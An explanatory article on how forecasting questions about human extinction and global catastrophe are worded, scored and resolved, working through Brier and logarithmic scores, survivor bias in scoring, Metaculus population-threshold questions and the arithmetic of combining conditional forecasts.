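# Forecasting questions about human extinction: how they are asked, how they resolve and what the answers show

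## Why a question about human extinction is hard to score

A forecaster answering a question about human extinction estimates the probability that humanity will die out by a stated date. Researchers and forecasting platforms have put such questions to volunteers, specialists in particular risks, people with strong records in forecasting contests and, more recently, AI models. The estimates matter because governments and donors have to decide how much to spend on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics or a loss of control over AI, with little past data to guide them.

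Forecasters normally earn trust by giving probabilities that are scored once the outcomes are known. Over many questions, the better forecasters get better scores. This does not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to resolve the question or collect a reward. Even without that problem, the probabilities are so small and the dates so distant that scores would be little help in judging who was right.

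### How an ordinary forecasting question works

A forecasting question has a wording, a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer, called resolution criteria. Declaring the answer is called resolving the question. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) collected 6,707 questions from three public forecasting sites (Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell) and described the usual cycle. Participants begin forecasting on a start date and can revise their numbers until a close date. The site later resolves the question and scores each participant on all their forecasts. A question about timing can resolve early, as with one in the collection about when the border between the United States and Canada would reopen (the answer was November 8, 2021).

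Much of the work in writing a forecasting question goes into its resolution criteria. Another question in the collection asked whether a Tesla would demonstrate fully autonomous capability before the end of 2021. It resolved "no", but without a definition of "fully autonomous", two readers could have disagreed about the answer. About half of the 6,707 questions had not yet resolved when Zou and colleagues compiled them, and some concerned events decades away.

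The standard measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) doubles these scores, which changes only the scale.

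The Brier score is popular because it rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q. The score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot affect p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term, (q − p)², is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Forecasting platforms do not always use one. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the rule on Good Judgment Open was improper, so a forecaster with correct beliefs could sometimes expect a better score by entering a much higher probability than they believed.

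The same algebra lets us compare forecasters even though nobody learns the true probability of a one-off event. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains that, over many questions, the gap between two people's average scores reflects the gap between their average squared errors. The comparison does need many questions. In the paper's example, a forecaster with a typical error of 15 percentage points has only about a 75% chance of beating one with a typical error of 20 points.

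Calibration is a separate test. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among the events they called 70% likely, about 70% happen. One question cannot show this, because a 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome.

Superforecasters are generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a large geopolitical tournament partly by moving its best performers into elite teams (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting tournaments*). *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that superforecasters' average Brier scores (lower is better) on more than 400 questions over four years were 25% to 70% lower than those of several competitors, including a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. But this record covers questions that experts had put between 10% and 90% likely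 in advance. The organisers chose that range to avoid questions that almost everyone would get right. The paper's example is whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow.

### Extinction, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Human extinction means the death of all humans, but several projects also count a very small surviving population as extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022, set the threshold at a population below 5,000, according to Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute. The question would therefore resolve "yes" if only 4,000 people survived, even if their descendants later repopulated the planet.

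A global catastrophe is an event in which roughly a tenth of humanity or more is lost within five years. The XPT asked whether more than 10% of humans would die. Other projects ask whether the population would fall by that much, a condition that is slightly harder to meet because births offset some of the deaths.

Existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", includes extinction but also permanent losses that leave people alive, such as lasting disempowerment. Ord's estimates run to 2120 and the XPT's to 2100, so the two sets differ in both definition and date. Questions about existential catastrophe are also hard to resolve, because survivors might see that humanity had lost control of its future but could not tell by any fixed deadline that the loss was permanent.

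### A score that only survivors collect

Suppose a platform promises a prize, less an amount proportional to the Brier score, and pays after the deadline. A forecaster believes that a disaster has probability p. If it happens, the forecaster survives to be paid with probability s. If it does not happen, the forecaster is certainly there to be paid. Assume also that they care only about the payment. A dead forecaster loses nothing through a bad score, so the expected penalty is

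p·s·(1 − q)² + (1 − p)·q²

The prize itself drops out of the calculation because the report has no effect on anyone's chance of surviving. To find the best report, take the derivative with respect to q and set it to zero:

−2ps(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 0

Rearranging gives

q = ps / (ps + 1 − p)

When s is 1 the formula returns q = p, the honest report. For any smaller s the best report is too low. Take someone who believes the disaster has a 10% probability and who expects to fare no better or worse than the average person:

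| Share of humanity killed | Chance of surviving to be paid (s) | Best report (q) for a true belief of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.55% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

The distortion is small for a catastrophe that kills 10% of people. For extinction, a forecaster scores best by reporting zero, whether they think it is 10% or 90% likely. Counting a population below 5,000 as extinction barely changes this. If 5,000 of about eight billion people survived, a forecaster who thinks extinction is 10% likely would score best by reporting roughly one in 14 million.

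The table's assumptions also favour the platform. A payment would arrive only if the forecaster, the organisation and its records all survived and some form of money still had value. After an event that killed 95% of humanity, s would probably be far below 0.05.

Replacing the Brier score with another proper rule does not help, because any proper rule rewards forecasters for reporting q, the probability of the disaster given that they are around to be scored. Correcting the answers afterwards is also difficult. The reported odds equal the odds the forecaster believes multiplied by s, so an analyst could divide by s to recover the belief, but would have to know what s the forecaster had in mind. A report of 0.55% corresponds to a belief of 10% if s was 0.05, and to about 36% if s was 0.01. If s was zero, the belief cannot be recovered this way.

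This does not prove that people do report zero, because the derivation leaves out that some forecasters care about the truth, or about how their reasoning looks to colleagues today. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* finds that only 5 of 157 forecasters in the XPT put the risk of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. But this is weak evidence about how people forecast when only survivors can be paid, because for dates after 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

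Other motives can also raise the forecasts. Karger and colleagues expect that people who see extinction as imminent will be the most likely to overstate the risk and deny doing so, because they think the stakes justify it. Paying forecasters for accuracy would normally discourage this, but on extinction questions it gives them no incentive to be accurate.

### Weak incentives at small probabilities

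Even a forecaster certain to be paid would have little reason to be careful. Someone who believes the probability is 0.1% but reports 1% has overstated it tenfold, yet the expected penalty is only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081 Brier points. At $10,000 per point, that is 81 cents. Someone who believes 50% and reports 60% expects to lose 0.01 points, about 123 times as much, although that error would matter far less to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

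Platforms that rank forecasters against the crowd can make the problem worse. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a question on which the crowd forecasts 5% and one forecaster knows for certain that the event will not happen. That forecaster beats the crowd by only 0.00125 points by reporting 0%. They note that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so answering this question perfectly would lower their average. A forecaster who wants to rank highly would do better to skip it. The possible gain is even smaller on an extinction question, where the crowd may forecast 1% or less.

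Karger and colleagues recommend switching to a logarithmic score. This is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is also proper, but it is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities. Reporting 1% when one believes 0.1% lowers the expected score by about 0.0067 points, roughly a third of the reduction from reporting 60% when one believes 50%. Reporting 0.1% when one believes 1% lowers it by about 0.014. A forecaster who says 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

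This is an improvement for rare events that leave people alive. It does not help with extinction, because even an infinite penalty cannot deter forecasters if nobody will be left to impose it.

Some scholars would use a scoring rule that penalizes underestimates of extinction risk more heavily than overestimates, because underestimating the risk is so much worse. Karger and colleagues oppose this because it would reward forecasters for exaggerating. They argue that policymakers should instead account for the unequal stakes when deciding how to act on an unbiased estimate. That seems right if the estimates are meant to be read as probabilities.

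Strong incentives also matter here because people's judgments of tiny probabilities are unstable. Psychologists have long known that people give these probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and otherwise neglect them. A forecaster would have to work hard to decide between 1% and 0.1%, and a Brier score gives almost no reward for doing so.

### One history, observed late

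Suppose two forecasters give 1% and 0.1% for extinction by 2100, and people are still here in 2100. An observer who started with no preference between the two forecasts should now lean only slightly towards the lower one, raising its probability from 50% to about 50.2%. The lower forecast also gets the better Brier score, 0.000001 against 0.0001. Because only a living person can do the scoring, the lower forecast will get the better score whenever the question is scored, even if 1% was exactly right.

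More questions would help if they were independent and resolved soon, but human extinction can't be repeated to supply them. Imagine instead a series of unrelated disasters, each with a true probability of 1%. A forecaster who says 0.1% scores slightly better than one who says 1% on every "no" and much worse on a "yes", so that a single "yes" outweighs about 180 "no" answers. After 100 questions there is still a 37% chance that no disaster has happened, in which case the worse forecaster is ahead. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) makes the general point that luck dominates early in a tournament and averages out only as the number of questions grows.

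These limits underlie a dispute between Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the superforecasters. Their joint paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013), distinguishes yes-or-no predictions from "vanilla" exposures, in which the size of the gain or loss varies. Vanilla exposures are sensitive to rare, extreme events and to errors in the model, while yes-or-no predictions are largely immune to both. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) complained that researchers too often use one as a stand-in for the other.

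The distinction matters most for questions about global catastrophe. A question with a 10% threshold resolves "yes" whether a tenth of humanity dies or nearly all of it. Extinction is closer to a true yes-or-no event, so the main difficulty is testing the forecast.

The two camps agree about testing more than their tone suggests. Tetlock and colleagues describe their opponents as holding that forecasting tournaments are doomed for probabilities below 10% or above 90%. On this view, it may take centuries to discover who is well calibrated about rare events, the evidence would still come from a single run of history, and nobody will ever know how lucky humanity has been to avoid a third world war so far. Tetlock and colleagues concede much of this. They see sound statistical reasons to expect their methods of improving judgment to lose their power as events become rarer, and they say nobody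 knows where the useful range ends.

Tetlock and colleagues reject the conclusion that one should stop estimating. Protecting institutions against every conceivable disaster would be ruinously expensive, so someone has to set priorities, and any ranking of dangers contains probability judgments whether or not anyone writes them down. Tetlock's collaboration with Taleb ended partly over this disagreement, and the 2013 paper was never finished. Tetlock and colleagues ask what an American president might have done differently in the autumn of 2019 if early warnings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to them, asks for proof that a move from 15% to 17% has ever made a difference in a practical situation.

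The examples are very different, and each side has picked the one that suits its case. A tenfold change in a small probability could clearly alter a decision, but we cannot use scores to check a difference of that size in forecasts of extinction.

Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction, so organisers have looked for other things to score. Some, including Metaculus, ask about population thresholds short of extinction, so that survivors could resolve the question. In some bets, the person who doubts that extinction is near pays the other now, and is repaid with interest if humanity survives to the deadline. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed rewarding skilled forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group, which gives a result within days. Other researchers score forecasters on near-term events whose outcomes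 ought to shift the long-term estimate.

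## How Metaculus defines extinction and catastrophe by population

For each yes-or-no question, Metaculus displays the community prediction, a median of its users' forecasts weighted toward recent ones. Users write many of the questions, and several users have tried to define the end of humanity by the number of people left alive. The forecasts below date from October 2025 or later, and the numbers in parentheses are Metaculus' question numbers.

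| Event | Opened | Forecasters | Forecast | Scheduled resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans go extinct before 2100 (578) | 12 November 2017 | about 1,700 | 1% | 2 January 2100 |
| Population falls by at least 10% in five years, by 2100 (1493) | 11 October 2018 | 413 | 35% | 2 January 2100 |
| Extinction within 20 years of falling below 400 million, if the population falls that far by 2100 (8103) | 4 October 2021 | 44 | 22% | 1 January 2125 |
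| AI causes the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100 (27035) | 11 August 2024 | 76 | 2% | 1 July 2100 |

### The wording of the four questions

jzima (2017), in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, chose the simplest wording, and the question has drawn far more forecasters than the other three. Its forecast has ranged from about 0.3% to 2% over the years.

A year later Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, set a much lower threshold. The decrease can happen "during any period of 5 years" and can have any cause. Forecasters disagree widely. In August 2025 the median was also 35%, and the range Metaculus displayed around it ran from 10% to 60%.

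The 10% question belongs to the Ragnarök series, which also splits the risk by cause and severity. For each cause, forecasters estimate how likely a catastrophe, if one occurs, is to become a near extinction, defined as a fall in population of at least 10% within five years and at least 95% within 25 years. A near extinction could leave 410 million of today's 8.2 billion people alive, which is more than the current population of the United States.

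The answers vary greatly by cause. For nuclear war, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), 196 forecasters gave a 5% chance that a catastrophe would become a near extinction. The figure was 7% for biological catastrophes and 1% for climate disasters. The AI version, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), once stood at 45%, with 241 forecasters and a displayed range of 13% to 86%. By August 2025 it was down to 22%. A commenter under Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, a question on a play-money prediction market, had quoted it at 75%. These swings are a reason to be cautious about multiplying the series' forecasts to estimate overall risk.

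In Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below* (2021), forecasters assume that the population has fallen below 400 million and estimate the probability that the survivors die out within 20 years. That threshold is about 5% of the present population, which is roughly the cutoff for near extinction. The 44 forecasters gave 29%, and the figure later fell to 22%.

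The newest of the four is lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024). According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), it was the "ultimate question" in a study that FRI ran with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. When the question had 44 forecasts on Metaculus, the median was 1% and the mean was 19.1%.

Extinction before 2100 would also count as a 10% fall in population, because the population must fall by 100% within some five-year period for the last human to die. A 10% fall must therefore be at least as likely as extinction, and the forecasts of 35% for the fall and 1% for extinction are consistent with this.

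The AI forecast is harder to reconcile with the extinction forecast. Forecasters give a 2% chance that AI alone will reduce the population below 5,000, but only a 1% chance of extinction from all causes. Both can be right only if AI is at least as likely to leave a few thousand survivors as to leave none. A more plausible explanation is that 76 people answered one question and about 1,700 answered the other, and that Metaculus rounds both figures.

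### What a question needs in order to resolve

If one of these events, or something close to it, happens, the survivors may disagree about how the question should resolve. To settle it, they need a measurable threshold, a period over which to measure it, and a data source that would survive the disaster. The rules also have to define who counts as human and, if the question names a cause, how to determine whether that cause was responsible. They should include a default resolution in case nobody can tell what happened.

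Zero is the easiest threshold to check, because anyone alive to check it knows that humans are not extinct. A threshold of 5,000 is probably the hardest, because the survivors might live in scattered groups on islands or at polar stations with no means of contact, and no group could tell whether the world total was 4,000 or 6,000. At 400 million there would probably be working governments somewhere, but their combined count could be wrong by tens of millions. Resolving the 10% question requires reliable counts from before and after the disaster.

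As the population grows, a fixed number of survivors also represents a larger percentage loss. Daily Maverick's *Humans could all be gone in 100 years if we didn't have babies* (2025) gives a projected peak of 10 billion by the 2080s. A 95% loss from that peak would count as a near extinction in the Ragnarök series, but it would leave 500 million people, too many to meet the condition of the 400-million question.

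### Deaths and net losses

Because births continue during a disaster, the deaths of 10% of people would reduce the population by less than 10%. The UN puts the present population at about 8.2 billion and, according to Manifold's *In which decade will the global human population rebound/decrease?*, expects it to reach 9 billion in 2037. That implies growth of about 67 million a year, or 333 million over five years.

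Now suppose that a disaster kills 820 million people over five years, exactly a tenth of the population, while ordinary births and deaths continue. The net fall, in millions, is

(820 − 333) / 8,200 = 5.9%

The 10% question would resolve "no". With a slightly higher death toll, the XPT's question about global catastrophe, which counts deaths, would resolve "yes". For the population to fall by 10%, the disaster would have to kill about 1.15 billion people, or 14% of humanity. That total includes 820 million deaths to produce the 10% fall and 333 million to cancel the growth.

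The assumption that ordinary births continue is generous, because people have fewer children during famines and wars. About 130 million babies are now born each year. If the disaster halved births for five years, there would be 325 million fewer babies and the net fall in population would reach 9.9%, almost enough for the question to resolve "yes".

There is a third way to measure the loss. Manifold's *Will climate change decimate humans before 2070?*, where traders gave a 19% chance, counts lost births as well as deaths and takes the UN's 2022 projections as its main baseline. The comparison is between the people who are alive and the people who would have been alive otherwise. Applied to the same disaster, with a baseline of 8.53 billion after five years, the three measures give different answers:

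| Measure | Births unchanged | Births halved |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the starting population killed | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Net fall in population | 5.9% | 9.9% |
| Shortfall against the projection | 9.6% | 13.4% |

The gap between deaths and net population loss will shrink as population growth slows. If growth stops in the 2080s, a disaster then that kills a tenth of humanity will also lower the population by about a tenth, provided births hold up. After the peak, the population will already be falling, so a disaster that kills slightly less than 10% could resolve the Metaculus question as "yes". A forecaster who expects most of the danger in the next two decades should therefore give clearly different answers to the two wordings, while one who expects it at the end of the century has less reason to.

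### Why low birth rates do not trigger the five-year questions

Many people who worry about the size of the population have falling birth rates in mind, but these alone would not soon produce a "yes" on the 10% question. A loss of 10% in five years means the population shrinks by about 2.1% a year. Even if all births suddenly stopped, the decline would start slowly, as an anthropologist writes in Daily Maverick. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so five years without births would lower the total by about 300 million, or 3.7%. The loss would pass 2% a year only after several decades, when a large part of the population had grown old, unless society broke down sooner.

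Birth rates that are merely low reduce the population even more slowly. A sustained decline of 2.1% a year removes about 47% of the population in each 30-year generation. With replacement at about 2.1 children per woman, that corresponds to a worldwide average of about 1.1. The average would have to stay there for decades, because a population with many young adults keeps producing children even when each couple has few. If the population does not peak until the 2080s, too little of the century is left for such a decline.

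The five-year window therefore separates sudden disasters from gradual decline, which is presumably why the series has one. It also excludes some very large losses. A population that shrinks by 2% a year loses 9.6% in five years, so the decline would never count as a catastrophe, even though almost two-thirds of the population would be gone after 50 years. It would not count as a near extinction either, because that definition also requires a 10% fall within five years.

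The extinction question has no such window, but its deadline has a similar effect. If births stopped completely in 2026, the youngest people would be in their seventies in 2100. The question would resolve "no" unless the collapse of farming and medicine had killed them first.

### Who would count the survivors

Population figures depend on censuses, registers of births and deaths, and the people who combine them into a world total. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would disrupt much of this work, and a worse one might end it. In *STAT 165 Final Project*, a student paper, Bobick and Mackin (2024) forecast when the population will fall to 400 million. They expected most sources of information to be out of date after a mass extinction event, so they assumed that anyone can observe the population directly, citing the Ragnarök series as a precedent.

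The assumption is reasonable for forecasters because it lets them think about the event rather than how the question will be resolved. But it doesn't provide a way to settle a dispute over whether the population fell by 9% or 11%. A Metaculus question about how many biological humans will be alive in 2300 has a better rule. It uses the latest report by the UN or "a comparable organisation representing the human species", so it could still be resolved if the UN no longer existed.

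The 10% and AI questions leave little time to count the population. Metaculus plans to resolve the 10% question on 2 January 2100, one day after it closes, but statisticians take months or years to estimate a year's population and often revise their figures later. The AI question leaves six months. The 400-million question leaves five years before its scheduled resolution even if the population falls below the threshold at the very end of 2099, because the 20 years would then run out at the end of 2119.

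Some questions in the Ragnarök series are due to resolve before the 25-year period in their definition would end. A nuclear catastrophe in 2095 could become a near extinction as late as 2120, but Metaculus has scheduled the nuclear question to resolve in May 2101 and the AI version in June 2101. The version for "other" risks, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2021), has a late enough date, at the end of 2124. Metaculus could postpone the earlier dates, and forecasters have to guess whether it would.

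For some questions to resolve on schedule, Metaculus would need to last far longer than any institution has. In its question *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020), 56 forecasters estimate how many years the population would take to get back above one billion. Their median is 1,300 years, and the question is scheduled to resolve in 5025.

### Who counts as human

Counting survivors also requires a rule for who is human. The Manifold question about extinction before 2030 takes its rule from a Metaculus question, almost certainly the one about extinction before 2100. It defines humans as biological creatures who either descend from people of around the year 2000 through a chain of live births, or could have viable offspring with such people. Someone who cannot have children therefore still qualifies by descent. A child from an artificial womb breaks the chain of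 live births but would normally qualify through the second test.

The rule excludes AIs and "ems", which are software emulations of human brains. If everyone chose to live on as software, no biological humans would remain and the question would resolve "yes", although most of those people might say they were alive and well. Commenters on Manifold noticed that those who had bet on extinction could then collect their winnings. A forecaster who thinks everyone could become software this century should add the probability of that to the answer, and a reader who takes the answer as the chance that everyone is killed will then overestimate that chance.

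Another Metaculus rule might lead to the opposite result. The question about recovery to one billion counts any creature that at least one Metaculus user from 2020 would judge to be human on meeting it. An emulated person with a convincing body might pass. This test is closer to the ordinary meaning of "human", but nobody in 2100 could carry it out.

The extinction question resolves "no" if even one person is alive anywhere in the observable universe, as long as whoever operates Metaculus knows about them. A known colony on Mars would therefore be enough for a "no" even if everyone on Earth had died, but a family surviving unknown in a bunker would not. Bobick and Mackin excluded permanent residents of other planets, even those who visit Earth, and anyone who cannot live without an electronic brain implant. A large enough migration to Mars could therefore reduce the population counted in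 their forecast as much as a plague would.

### Which deaths count as caused by AI

Three of the four questions apply to any cause, so survivors would not have to agree on what had happened. The fourth, on AI, needs a rule for deciding whether AI was the cause. In their study, FRI's researchers attributed an extinction to AI if AI had directly or proximately caused it, including cases where the extinction would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the year before. A related question in the Ragnarök series, about the date of an AI catastrophe, instead requires the catastrophe to be "principally due to the deployment of AI system(s)".

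The difference would matter if, for example, an automated warning system wrongly reported a missile attack and two governments then started a nuclear war that killed almost everyone. Without the false report there would have been no war, so FRI's rule would probably assign the deaths to AI. Under the Ragnarök wording, survivors could argue that the war was principally due to the people who ordered the launch, or to the weapons. The same war could also count as a nuclear catastrophe, so forecasts for separate causes can overlap.

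Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* sets a deadline for extinction instead of specifying a cause. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Extinction from an asteroid strike three years after AGI arrived would count. Survivors would not have to trace the cause, but someone would have to decide when AGI had arrived, and people already disagree about that. The median forecast among the 70 forecasters was 1%.

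### When nobody can decide

The simplest default when data is missing is to cancel the question. A Metaculus question about the number of patients at the Cryonics Institute, which stores frozen bodies in the hope of reviving them, resolves as ambiguous if the institute publishes no report that year "for any reason". Cancelling does little harm when the report is missing for reasons unrelated to the answer, but after a global catastrophe the missing data would be a sign of how bad things were.

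Suppose that a forecaster gives a 35% chance to a 10% fall in population and thinks that one such fall in three would also destroy the records needed to prove it. If Metaculus cancels the question in those cases, a proper scoring rule rewards the forecaster for reporting

(0.35 × 2/3) / (0.35 × 2/3 + 0.65) = 26%

The same distortion arises when only survivors collect a score, but here it can occur even if every forecaster lives. A default of "no" would make it slightly worse, since the best forecast to report would be 23%. A default of "yes" would remove it in this example, but the question would then also resolve as a global catastrophe if Metaculus went bankrupt or UN funding lapsed for ordinary reasons. A more careful rule would count missing data as a "yes" only if the surviving authorities agreed that mass deaths had caused the gap.

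Conditional questions will usually resolve by default because their condition won't be met. If the population never falls below 400 million this century, the 400-million question has no correct answer, and forecasters will learn nothing from it about their accuracy. If the population does fall that far and then recovers, survivors can resolve the question as "no", but if the answer is "yes", no human will be left to record it.

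Another question, which Metaculus lists beside jzima's, is even harder to score. Its 71 forecasters estimate when the last human will die if an AI catastrophe causes extinction before 2300, and their median is July 2046. The question has no answer if no such extinction happens, and if one does, Metaculus would need a nonhuman operator to enter the date.

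## Working out extinction risk from population forecasts

Metaculus users forecast both extinction and the smaller falls in population that would precede it. Multiplying those forecasts gives an estimate to compare with the 1% on the direct question about extinction. Another method uses questions about the size of the population in a future year. Forecasters spread their probability over all the possible sizes, and the probability they put on sizes near zero represents extinction.

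### Multiplying conditional forecasts

If humanity dies out before 2100, the population must at some point have fallen by 10% and then by 95%. The probability of extinction is therefore

P(10% fall) × P(95% fall, given a 10% fall) × P(extinction, given a 95% fall)

Metaculus has a question close to each term. In mid-October 2025, 413 forecasters gave a 33% chance that the population would fall by at least 10% within five years. At the end of that month, Metaculus showed a 10% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more. The 400-million question supplies the last term, with a 22% chance that the survivors die out within 20 years. The product is

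0.33 × 0.10 × 0.22 = 0.0073

or about 0.7%. jzima's direct question stood at 1%, and because Metaculus rounds to whole percentages, 0.7% would also appear there as 1%. Of the figures that go into such calculations, the chance that a biological catastrophe reaches 95% was still 7% in September 2026, but it covers only one cause and cannot replace the 10%.

The close match depends partly on the date of the forecasts. Using the 29% that Metaculus showed for the last term on 2 October 2025 would have made the product 1.0%. The range displayed around that forecast was 8% to 50%. Combining the low ends of this range and the range for a 10% fall gives 0.08%, and combining the high ends gives 3%.

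The two estimates are not fully independent either. In another project, Metaculus found that many of its best forecasters used related forecasts on the site to justify their own. A forecaster who has seen the 1% forecast on the direct question may choose conditional forecasts that fit it.

### What the multiplication assumes

The formula is exact only if each event is the same as the condition in the next question. Here the thresholds differ slightly, so a 95% fall can leave too many survivors to meet the 400-million condition. The chain of questions also misses some ways the population could fall that low. For example, one disaster might cut the population from 8.2 billion to 2 billion, and another might cut it to 350 million 40 years later, without either causing a 95% fall.

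The deadlines differ by more. The direct question stops at 2100, but the 400-million question allows 20 years after the fall, so it can count an extinction in 2119. If a fall below 400 million is equally likely in every year until 2100, and extinction, when it follows, takes ten years on average, about 14% of the extinctions in the chain would come too late for the direct question. Excluding them would lower the product to 0.6%. But the chain also leaves out extinctions that happen before 2100 but more than 20 years after the fall, which the direct question would count.

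Each forecast in the chain also has to account for the causes that led to that point. In late October 2025, the forecast displayed beside lbiii's question was a 27% chance that any global catastrophe would be due to AI. Forecasters gave an AI catastrophe a 22% chance of reaching a 95% population decline. AI therefore contributes 0.27 × 0.22, or 5.9 percentage points, of the 10% chance in the middle of the chain that a catastrophe from any cause goes that far. On these forecasts, AI would account for nearly 60% of near extinctions, although it would cause only about a quarter of catastrophes.

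The answer to the 400-million question should therefore depend mostly on AI. An answer of 22% would be right if, say, 35% of the collapses caused by AI and 3% of the others ended in extinction. A forecaster who pictured only a nuclear winter would answer 3%, and the chain would then give an extinction risk of 0.1% instead of 0.7%.

Swings in the AI forecast make such calculations unreliable. The Metaculus forecast for AI was 57% in December 2024. At that level, AI would contribute 15 percentage points, more than the 10% that forecasters later gave for the total.

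Even the lower figure fits badly with lbiii's question. The chance of an AI near extinction by 2100 comes to 0.33 × 0.27 × 0.22, or 2.0%, and forecasters also gave 2% to AI reducing the population below 5,000. Together, these forecasts imply that almost every AI catastrophe that killed 95% of people would also kill nearly all the rest. As with the direct question, the more likely explanation is that different people answered, although the view is coherent, since an AI able to kill billions might also be able to hunt down the survivors.

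Only 43 and 44 people answered the last two questions in the chain, and some may not have thought much about them. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thinks a new user could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community median.

Multiplying medians can mislead even when the same people answer every question. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of a 10% fall in population and, if that happens, a 1% chance that the fall reaches 95%. Another gives 33% and 10%, and a third gives 5% and 40%. Multiplying each forecaster's two answers gives probabilities of a 95% fall of 0.6%, 3.3% and 2%, with a median of 2%. Multiplying the median answers to the two questions gives 3.3%. In October 2024 the median on Tamay's question about a 10% fall was 30.0% and the mean was 36.1%, so using the mean for that question would raise the final product by a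 fifth.

### Whether Metaculus contradicts itself

There is another way to calculate the chance of a 95% fall, which is to work through the causes separately and add them up. Tamay, in *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, used the formula

P(near extinction) = Σ P(i causes near extinction, given that i causes a catastrophe) × P(i causes a catastrophe)

where i stands for AI, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and so on. With an 18% chance of a catastrophe this century, the sum came to 3.67%. The essay labels this "P(Extinction)", although it covers near extinctions too.

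Adding the causes' probabilities, which gives 3.67%, assumes that no two causes could both produce a near extinction. Tamay also calculated the risk assuming the causes were independent and got 3.64%. AI alone accounted for 2.6%, so overlap between causes could not have inflated the sum by more than about one percentage point. Tamay thought 3.67% was probably closer to the truth because one catastrophe can make another more likely. This is actually a reason to favor the lower figure, because if the individual probabilities stay the same, more overlap reduces the chance that at least one near extinction happens. The error makes little difference here because the two figures are almost equal.

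The choice of average has a much larger effect. Tamay used the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with good track records, instead of the community median. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* (MichaelDickens, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the two. The weighted forecasts implied a 3.66% chance of a 95% fall in population by 2100, and the community forecasts implied 12.16%. The forecast on the direct question about extinction was 0.3%. These forecasts seemed contradictory to MichaelDickens, who gave this as one reason not to rely on them.

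The choice of average makes little difference on ordinary questions. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107 for its weighted prediction and 0.108 for the community prediction. For a near extinction, the two predictions differ more than threefold, and there are no past outcomes by which to judge which is better.

A commenter on the post objected that extinction and a 95% fall in population are different events. By then the forecast on the direct question was 0.5%, and the commenter calculated a 3.5% chance of a 95% fall. The two forecasts are consistent if the survivors of such a fall would have a 14% chance of dying out. They would contradict each other if extinction were given a higher probability than the fall. Another forum user had once found such a case, with 2% for extinction and 1% for the fall.

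The reply is correct, but it does not settle whether the forecasts fit together, because Metaculus also asks how likely the survivors are to die out. Taking 22% for that probability gives:

| Chance of a 95% fall | Chance that survivors die out, if extinction is 0.3% | Extinction, if survivors have a 22% chance of dying out |
|---|---|---|
| 3.66% (weighted) | 8% | 0.8% |
| 12.16% (community) | 2.5% | 2.7% |

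The direct forecast of 0.3% was therefore too low by a factor of almost three on the weighted figures and about nine on the community figures. MichaelDickens was right to be suspicious, although the answers fitted together poorly rather than contradicting each other logically. Most of the gap had closed by October 2025, when the direct forecast had risen to 1% and the all-cause questions implied only a 3.3% chance of a 95% fall in population.

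### Asking for the whole distribution

A population forecast can give a probability of extinction even if the question doesn't mention it. Forecasters draw a curve showing how likely they think each population size is, and the probability they assign to zero is their probability of extinction. Because extinction is permanent, the population in 2122 would be zero even if the last person had died in 2060. The 2122 population might not show a lesser catastrophe, since a population that halved in 2050 could have recovered by then.

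Few measures other than world population would work. Zero deaths from terrorism in 2122, for example, could mean peace or extinction. Metaculus faced this problem in its Forecasting Our World in Data tournament, which asked for forecasts of 30 long-term measures up to 100 years ahead. It decided that nearly all the questions would resolve as ambiguous if humanity went extinct, with world population one of two exceptions.

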